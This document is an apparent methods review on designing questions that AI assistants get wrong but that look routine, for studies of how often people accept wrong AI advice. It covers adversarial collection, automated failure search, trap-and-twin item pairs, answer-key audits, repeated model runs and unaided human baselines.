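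These questions do suit reliance studies in one respect, which is that the models tested at the time were usually confident in their wrong answers. GPT-4o, for example, got 2.7% of the questions right, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was about 89 percentage points. The ideal question would produce this much misplaced confidence but be routine for an accountant or a nurse.

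Even expert review leaves many errors in the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument (2026)* reports that, in a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. For the user study in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find (2025)*, the researchers kept maths and trivia questions that GPT-4o got wrong, but found that a large proportion were hard only because they were ambiguous or had the wrong official answer. They went through the whole set twice to correct it and ended up with 300 questions.

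### Odd questions and one model's quirks

Questions that a model gets wrong may be unlike anything people would normally ask. One passage in Adversarial NLI is a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The question writer's statement, that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, is correct. The model got it wrong, but no one would ask an assistant about it.

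In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested how trying to fool a model changes what people write. They randomly assigned writers to work against BERT, against another model called ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups wrote questions about the same passages and earned 75 cents for every five questions. Those working against a model got another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. The 741 writers wrote over 150,000 questions.

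In a sample of the questions, those written against a model required reasoning with numbers more often than the control group's did. Models trained on questions written against a model tended to do worse on a broad range of questions from other sources than models trained on the control group's questions. This is indirect evidence that questions written against a model are less like the ones people ask in other settings.

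The same data suggest that trying to fool the model made questions only slightly harder. On passages where writers had fooled BERT at least once, its answers exactly matched the answer key for 29.6% of a random sample of their questions, compared with 32.5% for questions that the control group wrote about the same passages. The main benefit of the loop here was to show immediately whether each question had fooled the model. Skilled writers who revise a question many times, as the quiz writers did, may achieve more. But researchers who want routine items should consider asking people for realistic questions from their own work, without mentioning any contest, and keeping the ones the model gets wrong. The drawback is that a good model will get very few of them wrong.

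Kiela and colleagues accept that unnatural questions are a risk. They recommend giving writers real text to start from, as in the sentiment task, and combining what they write with ordinary data. Adding ordinary data is meant for training and testing models, and would not make an odd question less noticeable to a participant.

A question may also depend on a quirk of one model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three models on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original models had matched the official answer on none of the questions collected against them. The retrained models matched it on 11% to 20%, so some of the failures were specific to one trained copy of a model.

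This creates a fairness problem when the aim is to compare models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used each of 18 models in turn to filter four existing collections, then ranked all the models on the remaining questions. Filtering with stronger models generally made the questions harder for all the models. But all except the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when they had been the filter. In the two collections where several people had labelled each question, filtering with stronger models also left more of the questions on which those people disagreed. Phang and colleagues found similar but weaker signs of unfairness in Adversarial NLI and the questions from Beat the AI, where only a few models had served as targets.

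In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue more generally that collecting questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. A new model can score well by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the questions were chosen to expose the target model's mistakes. The method also tends to remove questions on skills that the target model has mastered, even though those skills are part of the task. Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers can use several target models and keep the questions from earlier rounds, but they concede that this guarantees nothing about future models.

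Fairness is mostly not a problem in a study of reliance on one assistant, because the researcher only needs that assistant to give participants wrong answers, whether or not other models make the same errors. It is a problem if the study compares two assistants using questions collected against only one of them. The other assistant will get more of these questions right, and the ones it still misses may be unusually hard, so the two groups of participants will get wrong advice on different questions. Researchers can avoid this by collecting questions against both assistants, or by showing both groups the same recorded answers under different assistant names.

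Bowman and Dahl's point about mastered skills matters more. A writer who searches for a model's weak spots will find different errors from those a user meets in ordinary use. How often participants accept the errors found by searching may not predict well how often they accept ordinary ones.

### Fooling the model without alerting the person

In the standard loop, the writer succeeds if the model gets the question wrong and other people confirm the right answer. For a study of reliance, the question must also seem routine to participants. Writers have no reason to try to make it seem routine if they earn nothing for doing so.

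The payment rule should therefore change first. Test readers could see each question without the model's answer and say whether they expect an assistant to get it right. The writer would earn the bonus only if most of them say yes, the model gets it wrong, and independent checkers confirm the right answer. A writer who resorts to riddles or contorted wording would then miss the bonus. A low limit on the number of tries should also help, since a question that the model gets wrong only on the tenth revision has probably picked up some strange wording.

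Question writers also need to see the model's full response. In Adversarial NLI, the model failed if it gave its highest probability to the wrong label, however narrow the margin. A chatbot's answer comes with an explanation and perhaps a warning, and a participant who reads "I may be mistaken about this" has a hint that the answer is wrong. Only wrong answers that show no signs of doubt should count. Writers should use the same model version, settings and tools as the participants' assistant, because a model that can search the web will fail on different questions from one that cannot.

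The drafts that the model answered correctly are worth saving. The last draft before the first failure often differs from the final question by only a few words, so it can serve as an item that looks nearly the same and is about as hard, but on which the model's advice is correct. Each participant should see only one of the two, since seeing both would draw attention to the change.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues used questions designed for human–AI teams. Quiz writers aimed for questions that neither people nor computers could easily answer alone, but where each could make up for the other's weaknesses. In the part of the contest that tested advice, 23 experienced players worked in teams. Each team gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI agents and then gave a final answer. Teams rarely gave up a correct answer for an incorrect suggestion. Gor and colleagues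 put this kind of overreliance at 1.7%, and the failure to adopt correct suggestions at 3.9%.

The low figure is weak evidence of how often people accept errors on routine questions. The players were experts who had just committed to an answer, and they saw two suggestions, which could contradict each other. They also knew the agents were fallible, since the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80% and some errors were memorable. In another part of the contest, one agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to silence that agent for the rest of the game. The 1.7% also excludes teams that switched from one wrong answer to another that an agent suggested, which counts as overreliance under the broader definition of accepting wrong advice.

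Questions that people can answer and leading models cannot still existed in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers (2026)* describes 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. A good question also takes a competent person enough effort that relying on the assistant is tempting. Someone who can count the loops at a glance doesn't need an assistant and will notice a wrong answer immediately.

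Meeting all these conditions takes many drafts. Suppose the model gets one draft in ten wrong, checkers confirm half of those, and a quarter of the confirmed questions look routine. Each usable question then takes 80 drafts, and a set of 40 takes 3,200. If the model gets only one draft in a hundred wrong, the set takes 32,000.

### Letting models write the questions

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the loop. One model, which can search the web and run code, writes a question and works out a reference answer. The target model then tries to answer the question. The program starts from questions in existing tests and alternates between looking for failures in new subject areas and making small changes to questions it has already tried.

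To decide which earlier question to build on next, the program gives each candidate a score:

score = (failures ÷ variants tried) + β × √(ln(variants of its parent tried) ÷ variants tried)

The "parent" is the question from which the candidate was made. The first term favours questions whose variants the target model has often got wrong. The second, weighted by the constant β, favours questions that the program has hardly explored. A question with 6 failures from 10 variants has a first term of 0.6. One with 1 failure from 2 variants has a first term of only 0.5, but may still rank higher because its second term is larger.

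The method finds failures quickly. Two of the stronger targets, Grok-4.1-fast and Gemini-2.5-flash, failed 35% to 54% of the time, depending on the test that supplied the starting questions. Huang and colleagues warn that other automated methods often count ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers as model failures. They reduce this risk by using only questions with a definite answer and checking the answers with tools. But a model still does much of the checking, so its mistakes could end up in the answer key. The search also doesn't select for questions that look ordinary to people or that people can answer, so a researcher studying reliance would have to test for both separately.

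The program's summaries of the target's failures may be more useful than its questions. It groups failures that seem to share a cause, and compares some of them with similar questions that the target got right. *ProbeAgent (2026)* extends the approach to agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. It produced 536 descriptions of types of failure from 1,244 explained failures, and reran agents on new tasks to see whether the same errors recurred. A researcher could give such a description to someone who works in the relevant field and ask them to write a routine task in which the error would occur. The writer wouldn't have to search for a weakness and could focus on making the task look ordinary.

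## Making a hard task look routine

To make a hard task look routine, its writer has to know how people decide whether an AI can do it. People seem to judge an AI much as they would judge a person. They expect it to succeed at tasks people find easy, and to handle tasks similar to ones it has already handled. Both expectations are often wrong, so an assistant can fail at a task that looks safe to give it.

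### Guessing what an AI can do

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The 18,972 responses covered 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer people saw did not change their estimate. When it did, the changes were fairly predictable. For example, seeing a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change people's minds about a question on metabolism.

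Such inferences would be sensible about a student, but a model can fail a question almost identical to one it has just solved. Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident in the model on a second problem with the same players in different positions, but it got that problem wrong.

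Vafa and colleagues also concluded that larger models can mislead people more than smaller ones when mistakes are serious. Of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if people would use a model whenever they were at least 50% sure it would answer correctly, and worst if they had to be 99% sure. The 99% result is weak because the eight scores differed by at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 and came from a statistical model of people's beliefs.

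Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute such errors to "human projection", the assumption that what makes a task hard for people also makes it hard for an AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It solved 82%, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got that problem wrong. People who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder, though their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of people predicting a human's results.

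How the AI is presented also affects projection. In another of their experiments, participants could learn over 60 rounds that the AI was better on hard problems and humans better on easy ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Anyone who tests how an item looks should therefore describe the assistant exactly as the main study will.

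Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared how hard people expected questions to be with how well 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 answered them. The questions included additions, anagrams and the names of nearby cities. The models did worse on questions that people expected to be hard, but in almost every subject they still made mistakes on the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Later models declined fewer questions than early ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead. People who checked the outputs often marked wrong answers as right, except on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

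Today's models no longer make many of these mistakes, but newer work still finds only a weak link between how hard questions are for people and for models. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* reports correlations between difficulty for students and difficulty for models of 0.32 on one examination and 0.33 on another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Each examination had over 3,200 questions. But in *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, people's difficulty ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. Items that look easy to people will therefore tend to be easy for the model too, and a writer has to look for the exceptions.

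People often consult an assistant even on tasks that look easy, so an easy-looking item can realistically prompt reliance. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people with access to a chatbot used it on 38% of easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, although only 20% of the answers in a separate group predicted using it. On these tasks, using the chatbot took about ten seconds longer than working alone.

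It is less clear how people react after they catch an assistant failing at something easy. In a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, parents saw useless answers from a parenting chatbot. When the answers were also unlike any mistake a person would make, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot rather than to articles, compared with 49% when the mistakes were more understandable. But Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no such effect on what 577 people would pay to use a diagram-drawing tool. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. More errors did lower the bids. So a participant who spots one trap may trust the assistant less on later items, whether or not the failed task looked easy.

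### Humanity's First Exam

The best recent collection of easy-looking questions that AI models get wrong is a test that Google researchers published in November 2026 in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The researchers first collected widely shared examples of elementary AI mistakes and used them to define types of task. They then wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to seem absurd.

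The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the close variants in each family. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five solved at least one version of every family at least once, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

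The single-try figure is discouraging for a study of reliance, because if 100 participants put an average question from this test to one of the top models, only two to four would get a wrong answer. The consistency figure is more encouraging, because a writer who tries several versions of an easy question will sometimes find one that the model gets wrong.

Requiring that a failure seem absurd selects questions that people expect a model to get right, but it also favours wrong answers that anyone would notice.

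### Difficulty that leaves no mark on the surface

A model can fail a routine-looking request because the decisive detail is in a second document. Suppose a supplier quotes £80 each for 50 chairs, then raises the price to £95 in a later email. An assistant that misses the email gives the total as £4,000 instead of £4,750. Late-2026 models still often fail at work of this general kind. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a test of 100 office chores with folders of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and outdated records. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 12 models, completed 62.5% of them. Chores can go wrong in many ways, so this figure does not measure how often a model overlooked a document. A model would probably rarely overlook one of only two short documents.

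Changing one condition of a common problem can also mislead a model that has often seen the usual version. Suppose a contract counts notice in working days rather than the usual calendar days. Ten days' notice given on Monday the 1st then ends on Monday the 15th, not Thursday the 11th. Late-2026 models seem to make such mistakes only occasionally in short texts. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, made no mistakes on statements designed to confuse language models. The drop in consistency on Humanity's First Exam suggests that small changes still matter sometimes, although that score combines changed and repeated questions.

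People also make this mistake. *FlowBench* (2026) tested spatial questions about scenes in which something moves. When the movement had changed which object was nearer, people identified the nearer object only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. A changed condition can therefore mislead more people than models, which would make it useless for measuring reliance.

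Irrelevant but tempting numbers are a third source of errors. Suppose a hotel has 40 rooms booked at £90 each, and six of the guests will arrive after midnight. The night's takings are £3,600, but a careless solver might subtract the six late arrivals. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether late-2026 models make this mistake, though they probably do so rarely in one-line sums. Only 3 of the 136 families in Humanity's First Exam test general arithmetic, perhaps because the researchers found few such questions that even one model got wrong. An irrelevant figure in a large spreadsheet seems more likely to cause errors, but a task writer would have to test this.

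Models also struggle with facts that people seldom write down. For example, Zhou and colleagues asked which city within 39 km of Akil, a small town in Mexico, has the most inhabitants. Their results cover only models up to 2023. A late-2026 model that can search the web may find such a fact if it is online, but not if only the people who work in a particular building know it. Most participants could not check that kind of answer either, so such items work only with people who know the fact from experience, such as receptionists who know which entrance closes early.

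Visual questions provide the clearest evidence that models still fail at tasks that look easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a pictured group have no steam rising from them. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5% of the visual problems, despite being strong at reasoning and programming. The six models tested also tended to solve different problems from one another. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

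But models do well on some visual tasks. On the spatial questions in *FlowBench*, GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of position comparisons correctly, compared with 87.2% for people. Its lead was larger on questions that depended on a distance threshold, at 85.6% to 71.3%. Models' weakness seems to be in particular operations, such as counting and tracing. Of the five families, a task writer in late 2026 would do best to start with these visual operations or with details scattered over many documents.

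### A trap and its twin

To find out which part of an item caused a model to fail, researchers can write a second version that differs only in the suspected cause. Here, the version with the hidden difficulty is called the trap and the other is called its routine twin. In this invented pair, the question is which of two brands has stronger underlying growth.

| | Routine twin | Trap |
|---|---|---|
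| **Brand A's sales** | 100, then 130 | 100, then 130 |
| **Brand B's sales** | 100, then 112 | 100, then 112 |
| **Interview note** | None | A's manager mentions that 28 of the rise was a one-off order |
| **Underlying growth** | A 30%, B 12% | A 2%, B 12% |
| **Right answer** | Brand A | Brand B |

Without the one-off order, Brand A's sales would have been 102, a rise of only 2%. The sales figures, the question and the arithmetic on the sheet are the same in both versions. A model that reliably answers the twin correctly but the trap incorrectly can read the sheet and calculate growth, so it must be overlooking the note or misjudging what it means.

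The pair does the same for people. Suppose researchers randomly give each participant one version, with or without an assistant, and the assistant recommends Brand A every time. The results might look like this.

| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine twin** | 90% | 95% | +5 points |
| **Trap** | 75% | 45% | −30 points |

The note lowers scores by 15 points for people without the assistant and by 50 points for people with it. The 15-point drop measures how much harder the note makes the task. The extra 35 points reflect the difference between getting right and wrong advice.

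This pair also lets both versions use the same advice. "Brand A, which grew by 30% compared with 12%" is right for the twin but wrong for the trap. If both groups see exactly these words, differences in style, length or tone cannot make the wrong advice more or less persuasive than the right advice.

Removing the note makes the twin slightly shorter, and the presence of a note may itself make people more careful. A stricter version would replace it with a harmless note of the same length, perhaps about an office move. A late-2026 model would almost certainly detect a single sentence beside a four-number table, so to get a natural error, a researcher would need to place the note among many pages of ordinary interviews, as in a larger consulting case with the same basic structure.

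### Checking the appearance

Writers know where the trap is in their own items, so they can't reliably judge whether those items look routine. Test readers, like those who help decide a question writer's bonus, should judge this instead. They should resemble the eventual participants and should not know the purpose of the ratings or that there are two versions. Each reads one version without the AI's answer and, before solving it, rates how hard it would be for them and how likely the assistant is to get it right.

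Both ratings are necessary because people may expect an AI to manage something they would find hard, such as multiplying two six-digit numbers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) has suitable wording, with separate 1-to-10 scales for how easy a task is for a typical language model and for a typical college graduate. The researchers asked another model for these ratings, but checking how hard a task looks requires human raters.

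*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found in a trial that people's difficulty ratings drifted as they saw more items. Someone who gives the first few items the lowest possible rating has no lower rating left if an easier item follows. Concrete answer options may help. Anthis and colleagues asked "How difficult does this task seem?" and offered answers such as one attempt, two attempts, or a task that the AI could not do with any instructions. Giving each rater only a few items should also limit the drift.

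Zhang and colleagues replaced the ratings with a measure of how much people agreed when they worked without AI. For a choice among five answers, it was:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The difficulty is 0 if everyone chooses the same answer and close to 1 if people guess at random. The measure ignores whether the popular answer is right, so an item counts as easy even if everyone picks the same wrong answer. This is useful for describing how hard an item looks, but it would misrepresent the brand trap. Suppose 70% of people notice the note and choose B, while 30% miss it and choose A. With two options, 0.5 replaces both 0.2 and 0.8 in the formula, so the difficulty is 0.6, even though both groups may have found the choice obvious. The direct ratings are better for traps of this kind.

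A trap and its twin should get nearly the same ratings. The researcher should decide beforehand how much difference is acceptable, rather than rely on the difference not being statistically significant, since a large difference can go undetected in a small sample. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, then 50 raters per version give a margin of error of about 0.8 points for the difference, and narrowing it to half a point takes about 120 raters per version. The raters should also see some ordinary tasks from the same line of work, because a trap and its twin can get matching ratings and both look odd.

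### Difficult in the right way

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, set three criteria for items in a reliance study. An item should require no special knowledge to attempt, take real effort, and have an answer that people can't simply find with a search engine. They chose two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. The 400 participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random, and answered again. Disclaimers and other changes to the advice reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people use good advice less.

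Bo and colleagues excluded questions that test only factual recall, because a participant who doesn't know the fact cannot reason about the advice. This exclusion rules out most facts that are rarely written down. For specialist work, "without special knowledge" has to mean without knowledge beyond what the participants use in their jobs. Cheating is also easier than it was, since a participant can now give a question or a photograph to another chatbot.

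The criteria do not require an item to look routine, and the items used did not. An LSAT question looks demanding, and nobody expects to count 856 jellybeans correctly from a photograph. Such items measure how people treat advice when they know they need help. A deceptively hard item must have the same three properties and also seem manageable at first sight.

The kind of difficulty also matters. Zhang and colleagues had 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple AI model suggested an answer, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. The highlights reduced overreliance when the decision was easy. This benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and for the hardest ones the highlights may have increased overreliance. If a biography fits both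 a physician and a surgeon, seeing which words the model used doesn't show which answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on mazes, in which explanations reduced overreliance on the harder tasks. A complex maze takes more effort, but it has one clear solution, and an explanation can make the AI's route easy to check. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of explanation, depending on whether they tested it only on ambiguous tasks or only on laborious ones. The brand trap takes little effort and is not ambiguous once the reader has seen the note, so its results may not apply to either kind of task.

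Zhang and colleagues chose their wrong-advice items from 30 biographies that the model had misclassified. They dropped 11 for which the most common answer among 12 volunteers matched the model's mistake, so a participant who agreed with the model was more likely to be following it. But this removed the mistakes that people and models share, which may be the hardest to catch at work. Researchers with an unaided baseline can keep some of those items.

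### Are these trick questions?

A critic could object that such items are trick questions, and that falling for a trick reveals little about how people use AI at work. This is true of some items. If the brand question asked only which brand's sales grew faster, Brand A would be the right answer even with the note, and an answer key that said B would penalise people for reading the question correctly. The item would also be unfair if the note were in tiny print or didn't make clear whether the large order would be repeated.

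A trap is fair if the materials contain everything needed to avoid it, the question has its ordinary meaning, and someone reading with the care the job normally requires would find the decisive detail. People who missed the detail should also accept the right answer once they see it. The brand trap is fair if participants are doing an analyst's work, because that work includes separating one-off orders from regular sales.

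Participants also need a fair chance to use the materials. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, people did reasonably well when they could look back and forth between the statements and the question, but fell behind several models when the researchers made rereading harder. The model needs a fair chance as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that comparisons can be uneven when people get instructions and practice and models do not. If participants learn in a briefing that the company ignores one-off orders, the model should receive the same briefing, because otherwise the researchers are partly responsible for its error.

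Some apparent traps are defective questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. One referred to a missing figure, and in another the supposedly correct option was garbled. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, researchers should suspect the key. They should also check the key when people get a question wrong. *FlowBench* re-examined every question that both human participants had missed and confirmed that the official answers were right. *HumanSightBench* recommends establishing, independently of model performance, that people can solve a question. This guards against choosing questions only because a model gets them wrong.

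The unaided baseline largely settles whether an item is a trick. In the invented results above, 75% of people working alone solved the trap, so the note was not unreasonably hard to find, and the drop to 45% with the assistant needs another explanation. If only 20% had solved it alone, the critic would have a good case that the item was a trick.

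## Testing each item before people see it

An item that looks routine can still be useless if its official answer is wrong, the model failed it only by chance, or it is so hard that nobody could do it without help. Researchers should check the answer key first, then measure how often the model fails, and then test how well people do on their own. The key comes first because a wrong key makes a model appear to fail every time, so further runs will not expose the error. Testing people comes last because it costs the most and few items are left by then.

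### The answer key

ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has 50,000 validation photographs, all of which people have since relabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new labels to check what researchers collect when they keep only the images that models get wrong. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one ordinary classifier missed, and 61% of those that all of 66 classifiers missed. Only 11% of the images that all 66 missed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what someone collecting hard images wants.

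Guo expresses the effect as a simple relation:

share of wrong keys among kept items = share of wrong keys in the pool × share of wrong-key items kept ÷ share of all items kept

The problem therefore grows as models improve. If 1% of the keys are wrong, as in the earlier example, wrong keys account for about a fifth of the apparent failures of a model with a 4% error rate, but half of them if the model's error rate is only 1%.

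The proportion of defective items can be much higher on expert questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In 86 cases the question or its official answer was defective, and in 4 the grader had rejected a correct answer. The remaining 8 were real errors by the model.

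A key must also list every answer that deserves credit. On another physics test in the same audit, the grader caused 40 of 56 apparent errors. For instance, it gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, two versions of GPT-5.6 each found three valid solutions that were missing from the key, and the best human found one. Other questions have no single right answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes 27 items on which all the generative models tested disagreed with the key. One asked which of two solutions to a geometry problem was better, though both were correct and differed mainly in typesetting.

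*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, uses a low-effort method to find wrong answer keys. The researchers checked the original exam papers for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys in a high-school exam and none in the other exams. The method misses wrong keys that the models agree with, which also do damage because the researcher will present wrong advice as right.

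Agreement among models on a different answer is a reason to check the key, but not enough to change it. In *From Small to Large*, a model audited the keys of medical questions without seeing other models' answers, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each key it had challenged. All twelve models had missed 94 of the questions, with at least eight choosing the same wrong answer according to the key. The challenge survived review on 59 of these, but the key held up on the other 35. Statistical warning signs can't replace reading the questions either. Those tested in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) flagged between two and four of nine items that experts had found to be flawed.

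A reliance study may need only 40 items, so its researchers can check each one thoroughly. Two people who know the subject should each solve every item from the participants' materials, without seeing the key or the model's answer. They should then read the model's answer and say whether a reasonable person could defend it. If so, the item needs rewriting. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam collection, also relied on human checkers, along with source documents, to establish that its questions were valid, and used model failures only to pick hard ones.

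Careful checking leaves fewer items, but they can still be hard. Guo took 5,735 images that most of the classifiers had missed and found 444 for which both sets of new labels supported only the original label. Models not used in the selection got 44% of these 444 right. They got only 22% right on the full set of 5,735, where about half of their errors were on mislabeled images.

### Repeated runs of the model

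A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that it will fail again. For example, a researcher might have 1,000 candidate items with correct answer keys and want to find the 100 that the model gets wrong 80% of the time. The model gets each of the other 900 wrong 5% of the time.

| Rule for keeping an item | Kept from the 900 | Kept from the 100 | Average failure rate on the next run |
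|---|---|---|---|
| **It fails once in one run** | 45 | 80 | 53% |
| **It fails at least four times in five runs** | Almost none | 74 | 80% |

A single run keeps 125 items, and more than a third of them are ones the model nearly always gets right. The stricter rule loses only six more of the wanted items and removes practically all the unwanted ones. Running every item once and then rerunning only the 125 failures four more times takes 1,500 runs instead of 5,000 and still yields about 66 good items.

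Real models show the same pattern. *EarthRecord* (2026) ran models three times on 226 questions about changes in land use over four decades of satellite images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got about 30 questions wrong in an average run, but only 15 wrong in all three runs. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), the scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol were not clearly different on the first run, but Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

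If a filter doesn't require repeated failures, testing more models makes questions more likely to pass by chance. Kelly and colleagues' filter for Humanity's First Exam accepted a question if any of five models missed it at least once in four tries. If each model errs on a question 2% of the time, the question has a 33% chance of passing such a filter (1 − 0.98^20).

An item's failure rate in the screening runs overestimates its true rate, because items that fail more often by chance are more likely to be selected. In the example, the 74 items that pass the stricter rule will have a failure rate of 89% in screening, although their true rate is 80%. Researchers should therefore estimate the rate from new runs.

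A model that fails an item in every test run may still be able to solve it sometimes. If it fails 20 runs out of 20, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, the upper 95% confidence bound (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). After five failures in five runs, the bound is 45%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, which is practical to test for a short question but may not be for a task that takes an agent an hour.

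These calculations assume that the test runs resemble the session. Participants rarely paste a question word for word, so some runs should use wordings that pilot participants typed. The researchers should also repeat a few runs shortly before the study begins, in case the provider has changed the model.

The failure rate matters most when participants use a live model. If the model fails 80% of the time on each of ten items, a participant has only an 11% chance of getting wrong advice on all ten. A researcher who shows everyone the same recorded reply needs only one wrong answer per item. The failure rate then helps in judging whether the error is typical of the model, which affects how far the results apply to people who use it at work.

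The best candidates are items that the model fails in the same way each time. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same mistake in all four attempts at one of the physics problems that Ansari and colleagues examined. It used a wavelength that the question excluded, though the rest of its reasoning was sound. A careful reader who knows some physics can catch that kind of mistake by comparing the answer with the question.

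### The unaided baseline

If nobody can solve an item alone, people who accept the model's answer are guessing rather than letting it override their own judgment. If 20% of participants would solve an item unaided and everyone accepts the model's wrong answer, accuracy falls by only 20 points, because the other 80% would have been wrong anyway.

A low baseline also means a study needs more people to detect harm. Suppose wrong advice turns 40% of the correct answers people would have given into wrong ones. Accuracy on an item with a 75% baseline falls to 45%, and a study with about 38 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. With a 20% baseline, accuracy falls to 12%, and the study needs about 330 people per group for the same chance.

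A baseline between about 60% and 90% seems sensible for most studies of displaced judgment. By the reasoning above, the ideal would be 100%, but when everyone can do an item easily, they tend to spot a wrong answer at a glance and have little reason to ask for help. This range is a rule of thumb, and an item that everyone solves after ten minutes of tedious checking may be excellent.

Multiple-choice items need a correction for guessing:

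share who know = (share correct − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate)

For a good trap question, the raw percentage of correct answers is closer to the share of participants who knew the answer than a percentage corrected for guessing. The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, so on a question with two options it reduces 75% correct to 50%. But a good trap draws people who miss the decisive detail to the tempting answer, so few of them get it right by luck.

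Many published human scores are unsuitable as baselines. The human score of 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions, comes from nine people. Nine is enough for a rough average but not for choosing items. If seven of the nine solve an item, its true solve rate could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. With 30 people and a solve rate of 60%, the margin of error is still about 18 points either way. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 100 people.

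Other human scores include help from AI. In *SlackBench* (2026), a test of work on software projects, three researchers who could use tools such as Claude Code averaged 84.5%. The two people who attempted each task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) could also use Claude Code. Such scores are useful for comparing an AI agent with professionals as they now work, but they are weak evidence of what people can do unaided. Allowing participants to search the web has a similar drawback, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Giving participants a fixed set of documents is safer.

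People and the model should also be tested on the same items. *CIVI* (2026), a test of finding civic information, has over 4,000 questions, but people answered only 150 of them, so it compares people and models on those 150. People scored 92.7% and the best model 77.3%. These scores are averages, and to choose items, researchers need the human score on each question that the model failed.

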